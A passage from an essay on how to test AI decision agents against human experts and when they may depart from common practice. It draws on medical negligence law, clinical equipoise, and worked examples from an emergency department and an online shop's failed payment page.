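### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

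Even a randomized trial can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses cases in which the recorded outcome is a proxy for what people care about. Courts can't observe every crime, so studies often use re-arrest. But re-arrest also depends on where the police look, so an algorithm could seem accurate because it predicts police activity.

A proxy can also leave out part of the goal. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law required judges to predict only one thing. They warn against applying the same argument to sentencing, where judges also consider remorse and deterrence. An algorithm that predicted reoffending better than a judge could still lead to worse sentences.

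The AI Clinician's creators and critics disagreed about proxies too. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to get credit for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, because doctors use these drugs to raise it and can see the effect almost immediately. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments in past trials had improved blood pressure and other measurements while making patients more likely to die, so they used survival at 90 days. Survival is the better test of whether an agent helps patients, but there is only one result for many decisions, so it gives little idea of which ones were good.

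When only an imperfect proxy is available, it helps to choose one whose errors count against the claim. Mullainathan and Obermeyer treated a test as successful if the patient then got a stent or heart surgery. Some of those patients may not have needed the procedure, which would make testing look more useful than it was. The study still found too much testing, so this flaw can't explain the finding.

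### Beating the average and beating the best

An agent can be better than the average expert and worse than the best one. The three experts who each judged 1,000 patients had an average cost of 177, and A's was 115. An agent with a cost of 150 would beat the average, but the hospital would do better to give A's decisions more weight or have A train the others. The gap between the average expert and the best one depends on how much experts differ. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behavior. This estimate doesn't rule out that some judges predict very well.

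In the *Science* study, o1 was about seven points ahead of the two physicians' average at admission, but less than three points ahead of the better one. The better of two physicians may also be far from the best in the hospital.

Finding the best expert takes care because the top score in a group is partly luck. If ten radiologists are each right 70% of the time and read 50 X-rays, the highest scorer will typically get about 80%. An agent that is right 75% of the time would then seem worse than the best radiologist, although it is better than all ten. The tester can avoid this by using one set of cases to pick the best expert and another to compare that expert with the agent.

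### When no outcome will ever arrive

When nobody will ever find out the right answer to a decision, a tester can still check whether the agent contradicts itself. The hospital could give the agent the same patient twice with the symptoms in a different order, or with a different name. It could also lower only her oxygen level, which should never lead the agent to rate her case as less urgent.

If a question has only one right answer and someone gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. So even without a reference panel, we know that the share of wrong answers is at least half the share of contradictory pairs. Pathologists who reread biopsy slides with abnormal cells contradicted their earlier diagnosis 47% of the time, so at least 23% of those readings must have been wrong.

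The calculation gives only a minimum error rate. A program that called every slide harmless would never contradict itself, but it would miss every cancer. An agent may therefore be wrong more often than the experts even if it contradicts itself less often. Contradictions also don't count as errors when a case has several acceptable answers.

Gottesman and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their sepsis system by training it five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the step that sorts patients into groups. The four later versions matched the first on just 26% of treatment choices. Some of the differences may have been between doses that work equally well, but the researchers had no reason to prefer one version to another. A hospital could run this check in a few days and reject an unstable agent before paying for expert graders or a trial.

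## Choosing between imitating, aggregating and exceeding

A hospital can test whether an agent makes better decisions than its physicians, but the agent also needs rules for the months before the results arrive and for cases no test covers. The agent can do what the physicians usually do, follow their combined judgment, or depart from both.

### The best case for each strategy

Imitation makes an agent predictable. If it treats patients the way the hospital's physicians do, nurses know what to expect and can spot an unusual order. A patient who is harmed can compare the agent's decision with what physicians normally do. Common practice may also contain knowledge that nobody wrote down, like the "sixth sense" that led a fire officer to leave a burning house in time.

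But an agent can't acquire that knowledge from a log that leaves out the cues. Practice can also be out of date. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) cites research showing that doctors can take up to a decade to adopt a better treatment, even when nobody disputes that it is better. These are good reasons not to treat practice as decisive, but weaker reasons not to start from it and require evidence from anyone who wants the agent to do something else.

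Aggregating experts' judgments removes errors that only one expert makes. It also has some claim to legitimacy, because no patient's treatment depends on one physician's quirks. But a panel has no special authority over what a patient should want, and its vote can make a shared error look more authoritative. Aggregation is therefore easiest to defend for questions of fact on which experts make different mistakes.

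The argument for exceeding the experts is that their errors hurt people. If a hospital's physicians overlook a certain kind of heart blockage, an agent trained to agree with them will overlook it too, even if the hospital knows about the error. Peters describes how oncologists were once so sure of radical mastectomy, a disfiguring breast operation, that they prevented trials of it for decades. Thousands of women had the operation for no benefit.

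Berz (2026) warns in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that an agent that is better on average can still be worse for some patients. Suppose 900 patients have the common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. Physicians make the wrong decision for 10% of each group, while the agent is wrong for 5% of patients with the common form and 30% of those with the rare form.

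| Who decides | Errors, common form | Errors, rare form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Agent for the common form, physicians for the rare one | 45 | 10 | 55 |

Patients with the rare form would be right to object to the agent. Their objection supports limiting the agent to the kind of patients for whom it has been shown to work well, since the last row is better than either of the others. That requires telling the two forms apart before anyone decides on treatment.

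### How English courts judge unusual treatment

Courts have long had to decide when a doctor may do something that other doctors would not. In the 1957 case *Bolam*, a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. The court ruled that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper.

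The Bolam test works like an acceptable set, since a practice can pass without being the most popular one. The surgeon Anthony Perera describes a 1995 case, *Defreitas v O'Brien*, in which the judge held that support from as few as 11 surgeons out of a possible thousand could be enough. Charles Foster points out that judges' deference to doctors can become circular, because judges rely on what good doctors do and doctors do what they think judges expect.

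In 1997 the House of Lords added the requirement that a body of expert opinion have a logical basis. The case, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, concerned two-year-old Patrick Bolitho, who had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. The court had to decide whether a competent doctor could have chosen not to put a tube in his airway. Timms Law's *Bolitho Test* reports that five of eight experts said no and three said yes. The trial judge found the case for the tube appealing as a layman, but declined to substitute his own view for the experts'. Lord Browne-Wilkinson agreed with him, but held that experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks and benefits.

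For an answer key, this means asking the experts to justify each option and removing any that nobody can justify. The check works best on options that experts favor out of habit. It can't settle a disagreement like the one over Patrick Bolitho, where both sides had reasons.

The patient has the right to choose among acceptable treatments. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

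In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors decide which treatments are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports them, and patients choose among those treatments. A cardiologist had decided against anti-inflammatory drugs for a man and had not mentioned them to him, and he later died of a cardiac arrest. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of opinion supported her decision, so she was not negligent. The judges gave the example of a doctor who, with such support, considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable. She must discuss those four with the patient but not the other six.

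### American law and the move away from custom

In most American negligence cases, following the custom of one's trade is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Legal scholars long believed that medicine was an exception, where custom set the standard. Courts doubted that juries could judge medical practice, and they trusted doctors to put patients first.

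Peters argues that this rule protected obsolete treatments and exposed doctors who had moved on to better ones to liability. It was also hard to apply, because expert witnesses seldom know what share of their colleagues would have done the same. Peters quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that measuring what practitioners do and making it the standard would carry "a high risk of installing an inappropriate practice". A developer who grades an AI agent against a log of what practitioners did takes the same risk.

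Where doctors are divided, many US states accept a "two schools of thought" defense, but they disagree about how much support a school needs. *Jones v. Chidester* (Papadakos, 1992) concerned a surgeon whose patient suffered nerve damage after an operation with a tourniquet. Pennsylvania's highest court required support from a "considerable number" of respected physicians and said a small minority was not enough, but declined to give a figure. Arizona and Florida require only a "respectable minority". The eleven surgeons who could suffice in England might not be enough in Pennsylvania, so anyone who builds an acceptable set should state how much support an option needs to be included.

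In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence US courts, approved a new standard for medical negligence. It defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" by similar providers in similar circumstances. A jury can therefore find that a common practice was not good enough. According to the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), states may adopt the standard at different times, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Peters thinks the change is smaller than it looks, since nearly half the states had already dropped the rule that customary practice defines reasonable care.

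The new text also lets doctors defend themselves by showing that they followed an authoritative guideline, but patients can't use a guideline in the same way to prove negligence. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that many guidelines conflict with one another or come from groups with something to gain. Both advised on or took part in the project, and Peck heads a litigation center. Their point about quality also applies to an agent, because following a guideline is a weak defense when the evidence behind the guideline is weak.

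All these rules were designed to decide whether a doctor should pay for an injury. They set a minimum, so an agent that always stays within the law could still give patients much worse care than the best physicians do.

### When an AI system departs from practice, or a doctor ignores it

Few courts have ruled on medical AI, so most legal work on it is prediction or proposal. Berz argues that under English law, doctors don't have to follow an AI system just because it is more accurate on average. A duty to follow it could arise if regulators had approved the system, a body such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it for that use, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who then ignored it would need a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the system performs badly for patients like theirs.

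A doctor can also be negligent by following the system. Berz thinks NICE's endorsement may not be enough of a defense if the doctor relies on the system outside its intended use, or accepts a result that clashes with the patient's symptoms without checking it.

The most debatable part of Berz's position is the demand for an explanation of each recommendation. Berz accepts that physicians can rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, but argues that AI systems have no equivalent. If an agent did better than physicians in a good randomized trial, much of the difference between drugs and AI systems would disappear. An explanation would still help a doctor notice that a patient was unlike those in the trial.

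American doctors face a similar problem. In a 2019 analysis described by HealthExec, W. Nicholson Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defense for unusual treatment well before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice. In the meantime, Price and colleagues considered it safest for doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. A hospital that followed this advice would not benefit when the AI's recommendation was better than the doctor's plan. But the legal scholar Sara Gerke told Physicians Practice (2026) that the standard of care may be changing faster than most physicians realize.

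Nearly all of this work assumes that a physician makes the final decision. In an interview with Medical Economics (2026), a lawyer said that several US states make a medical professional responsible for approving or rejecting AI recommendations. If an agent writes prescriptions by itself, no professional approves each one, so the hospital has to decide beforehand who is responsible.

### Clinical equipoise

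Medical researchers have a rule for cases where nobody knows which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued against the earlier view that a doctor could enroll patients in a randomized trial only if she had no preference between the treatments. He called this theoretical equipoise and argued that requiring it would make most trials impossible, because a hunch or the first few results would be enough to end it.

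Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when experts as a community have not agreed on which treatment is better. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may still enroll patients in a trial if she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also have a reasonable chance of settling the dispute. Freedman argued that good medicine depends on evidence that convinces the profession, so one doctor's preference carries no special moral weight.

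London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, add that at least a "reasonable minority" of informed experts must favor each treatment, though the split need not be even. This ensures that nobody in the trial gets care that all experts consider inferior. They recommend starting a trial when a small group begins to favor something new, because if researchers wait until experts have formed two camps, the results may not persuade anyone. In 1970, for example, many physicians refused to believe a well-run trial that found the diabetes drug tolbutamide ineffective and possibly harmful.

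Under this rule, an agent that recommends something no physician would do doesn't put the profession in equipoise, however high its estimate of the benefit, because no reasonable minority of experts supports the recommendation. The agent's developers first need evidence that would persuade some experts, such as a year of recorded predictions checked against patients' outcomes. London and colleagues leave open how many experts make a reasonable minority.

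### A procedure for choosing

An organization can combine the three strategies by asking why experts disagree, or why they might all be wrong, and choosing the strategy that fits the cause.

1. If the experts lacked information, the agent should get it. Asking is cheap, and missing context was the clearest sign of disagreement among the physicians who graded health conversations.
2. If they agree on the facts but weigh the consequences differently, the person affected should choose. Where there is no such person, or the choice affects many people, it belongs to whoever has authority over the matter. Expertise in reading X-rays does not include knowing how much a patient dreads surgery.
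3. If they make independent errors about the facts, the agent should follow their combined judgment, since the errors partly cancel out.
4. If they share an error and outcomes can reveal it, the organization should test a departure from practice and allow it for the kinds of cases in which it worked. A vote would only preserve the error.
5. If no available evidence can settle the question, the agent should stay within the acceptable set, and the organization should run a trial if it can. Departing from practice would expose people to a risk without a known benefit.

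The order of these steps matters. Taking a vote before asking for missing facts produces a confident answer to an incomplete question, and taking one before settling whose values count lets the panel overrule the patient. It also makes sense to combine the experts' judgments before looking for errors they share, because an answer that departs from theirs should have to beat the best they can do together. One case may go through several steps, since it can involve a missing fact, a difference in values and a disputed probability.

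When there is no time to ask, the agent should take the acceptable action that is easiest to reverse and call a person. If even the urgent options are risky, the organization needs to have ranked them in advance.

### A patient with a faint shadow

Suppose a woman comes to the emergency department with a cough and a faint shadow on her X-ray. In the log, physicians gave antibiotics to six out of ten such patients and sent the others home with instructions to return if they got worse. A panel considers both approaches acceptable.

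The agent first looks for missing information. It checks for an older X-ray, since a shadow that was there last year is probably a scar, and asks about allergies. There is no older X-ray, and the patient has no allergies. Three radiologists then read the X-ray separately, and the hospital's statistical model uses their readings and her symptoms to estimate a 20% chance of pneumonia.

At the hospital's usual weight of seven for a missed pneumonia, treatment is worthwhile above 12.5%, so she should have antibiotics. But she tells the agent that her last course of antibiotics made her very ill, that she lives near the hospital and that she would gladly come back. If a needless course is twice as bad for her as the hospital assumes, treatment is worthwhile only when

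7p > 2(1 − p), or p > 22%.

At 20%, waiting is now the better choice. The agent should explain both options and let her decide, without expecting her to do the calculation. An agent that followed the majority vote or copied the log perfectly would have given her the antibiotics.

Now suppose CT scans of similar patients show that shadows of one particular shape are almost never pneumonia, although nearly every physician treats them as pneumonia. Because the outcome of this shared error is observable, the hospital can test withholding antibiotics from patients with these shadows, then let the agent follow that rule for shadows of that shape only. If physicians are also split between two antibiotics that nobody has compared, the agent should use one of them, and the hospital should consider joining a trial.

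### A payment page that stops working

The same procedure works differently when an agent runs computer systems. Suppose an online shop installs a new version of its software and its payment page fails four minutes later, while ten customers a minute are trying to pay. In similar cases in the log, some engineers restored the old version, which takes 5 minutes, and others repaired the new one.

The agent should first check whether the old version can read the 40 orders that customers placed with the new one. If it can, the only harm from going back is 50 failed purchases (ten a minute for 5 minutes). The check takes seconds and may resolve the engineers' disagreement.

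If the old version can't read them, going back also loses 40 paid orders. The engineers estimate separately that a repair would take 20, 30 and 90 minutes. If their errors are independent, the median of 30 minutes is a reasonable combined estimate, and it implies 300 failed purchases. Let one lost order be as bad as k failed purchases. The two options are then equally bad when

50 + 40k = 300, or k = 6.25.

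The company should go back to the old version if k is lower than this value and repair the new one if k is higher. Engineers have no special knowledge of k, so the manager responsible for the shop has to set it, preferably before anything breaks.

The largest difference from medicine is in testing for shared errors. Suppose every engineer restarts the servers first, and the log shows that the page usually recovers soon afterward, though it might have recovered anyway. A hospital can't give the same patient two treatments and compare the results, but the company can recreate the failure a hundred times on a copy of its system and restart the servers in only half the runs. If restarting makes no difference, the agent can skip it. The copy may behave differently from a system with real customers, so the company should try skipping the restart on small failures before large ones.

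The agent has no such evidence when it faces a completely new kind of failure. It should then choose an accepted action that it can undo, such as sending customers to a backup system, and wake an engineer.

### Authorizing and disclosing a departure

An agent should not authorize its own departures from common practice. It may have found a real error in that practice or made one itself, and the hospital can't tell which from the agent's confidence. Berz argues that individual clinicians can't be expected to judge a complex AI system either, so institutions that can should bear much of the responsibility.

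In a hospital, a clinical committee that includes people from outside the project could approve a departure for a defined kind of patient, with an expiry date and a list of results that would end it early. The patient still decides whether to accept it. For the payment page, the manager responsible for the service could approve a departure with advice from engineers. Stopping a departure should be much easier than starting one, so any physician or engineer on duty should be able to do it at once.

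The agent should tell the person affected that its recommendation is unusual, what most practitioners would do, why it recommends something else, and how strong the evidence is for people like them. Under *Montgomery*, doctors have to disclose risks and alternatives that a reasonable patient would care about, and most patients would probably want to know that their own physician would have done something different. A full account of the model's design would not help them choose, and the judges in *McCulloch* worried about bombarding patients with information.

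The hospital needs a fuller record than the patient does. The hospital's record should include what the agent saw, which version was running, what it recommended, who approved the departure and whether anyone overruled it. Berz points out that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. The EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk AI systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, which is short given that a medical error may take years to come to light.

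### The cost of uniformity

Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same agent, and physicians consider two drugs equally defensible for a certain infection. If the agent always picks the first drug, the hospitals will soon have 100,000 records of that drug and none of the other, so nobody could learn from the records whether the second drug is better.

Much of what researchers know about experts' errors comes from comparing experts who decide differently. The studies of heart tests and bail decisions were possible because some shifts tested more patients than others and some judges were stricter. If one agent had made all those decisions, researchers would have had nothing to compare. The agent would also repeat its mistakes everywhere, and a second opinion from another copy would not catch them. Over time, the log would fill with the agent's decisions, and a new version trained on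 it would imitate the agent instead of the experts.

This is a poor argument for keeping bad practice. Patients shouldn't get a worse treatment so that researchers have something to study, and accidental variation is hard to learn from. Hospitals can keep the useful variation by having physicians decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's advice, and by deliberately varying treatment where the profession is uncertain which option is better and patients consent.

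A shared agent could make this easier. The trial in the earlier example needs about 6,400 patients. A hospital that sees 64 suitable patients a year would need a century to find that many, but 100 such hospitals using the same agent could do it in a year. Once the results have convinced physicians on both sides, the hospitals should stop randomizing and have the agent recommend the better drug.
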